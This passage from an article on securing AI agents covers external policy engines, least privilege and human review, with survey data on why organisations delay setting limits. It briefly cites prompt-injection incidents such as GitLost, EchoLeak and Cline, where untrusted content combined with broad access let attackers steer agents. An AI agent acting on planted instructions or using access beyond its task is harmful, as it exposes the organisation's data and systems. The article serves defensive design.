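The clearest advice on where to put the limits comes from a group that includes Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes their rule that "the model is never the control". They recommend refusing every tool call unless a policy engine outside the model allows it, and call this the most critical design pattern for securing agents. AWS too has a commercial interest here, because it sells cloud services to companies that run agents, but the advice agrees with the experiments on external monitors.

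They also advise against giving any one agent all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and GitLost and EchoLeak both depended on it. An operator who reviewed those permissions one at a time might have approved each, since the danger came from having all three together.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, names identity and privilege abuse as a major threat in its guidance for agentic applications, according to ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*. This includes misuse of delegated permissions and of access that an agent inherits. In the UK, David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre advises imagining an attacker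 using the agent's tools directly. For Cline, that would have meant asking whether every GitHub user should be able to run shell commands.

US officials made similar recommendations at an event in October 2026, though not as official policy. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture said agents should receive minimal privileges instead of inheriting an employee's access. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended placing controls outside both the agent and the model.

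The speakers disagreed about human review. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be involved, but Rojas doubted that agencies had enough staff to do this at every step. Rittenhouse, Johnson and their co-authors reserve review for high-impact actions and let low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high. This would reduce the number of requests that tired reviewers approve without reading, if the operator classifies the actions correctly.

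### Why organisations postpone the limits

Most respondents to Illumio's survey considered restricting an AI system's access more important than anticipating every possible attack. But when choosing their two main controls, only about a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the least popular option. Instructions and constraints built into the AI system were among the most popular. Sixty-two percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

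Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara says the gap exists because organisations struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and are reluctant to disrupt a workflow that people find useful. They therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes", he told Help Net Security.

Temporary access can become permanent in the same way. The ITPro column by a manager at JumpCloud, which sells identity management, describes teams that start a pilot with an existing account or key. The pilot becomes part of normal work, and the original token stays active while new tasks add permissions. In JumpCloud's own survey of 800 IT leaders, only 21% had controls for non-human accounts.

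Operators have some reason to delay, because restricting an agent before knowing its tasks will block legitimate work. But the first limits don't have to be complete. Nandakumara recommends starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would most harm the organisation, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and restricting it to those. For an agent that sorts issues, the list might include reading reports and code and adding labels, but not running commands.
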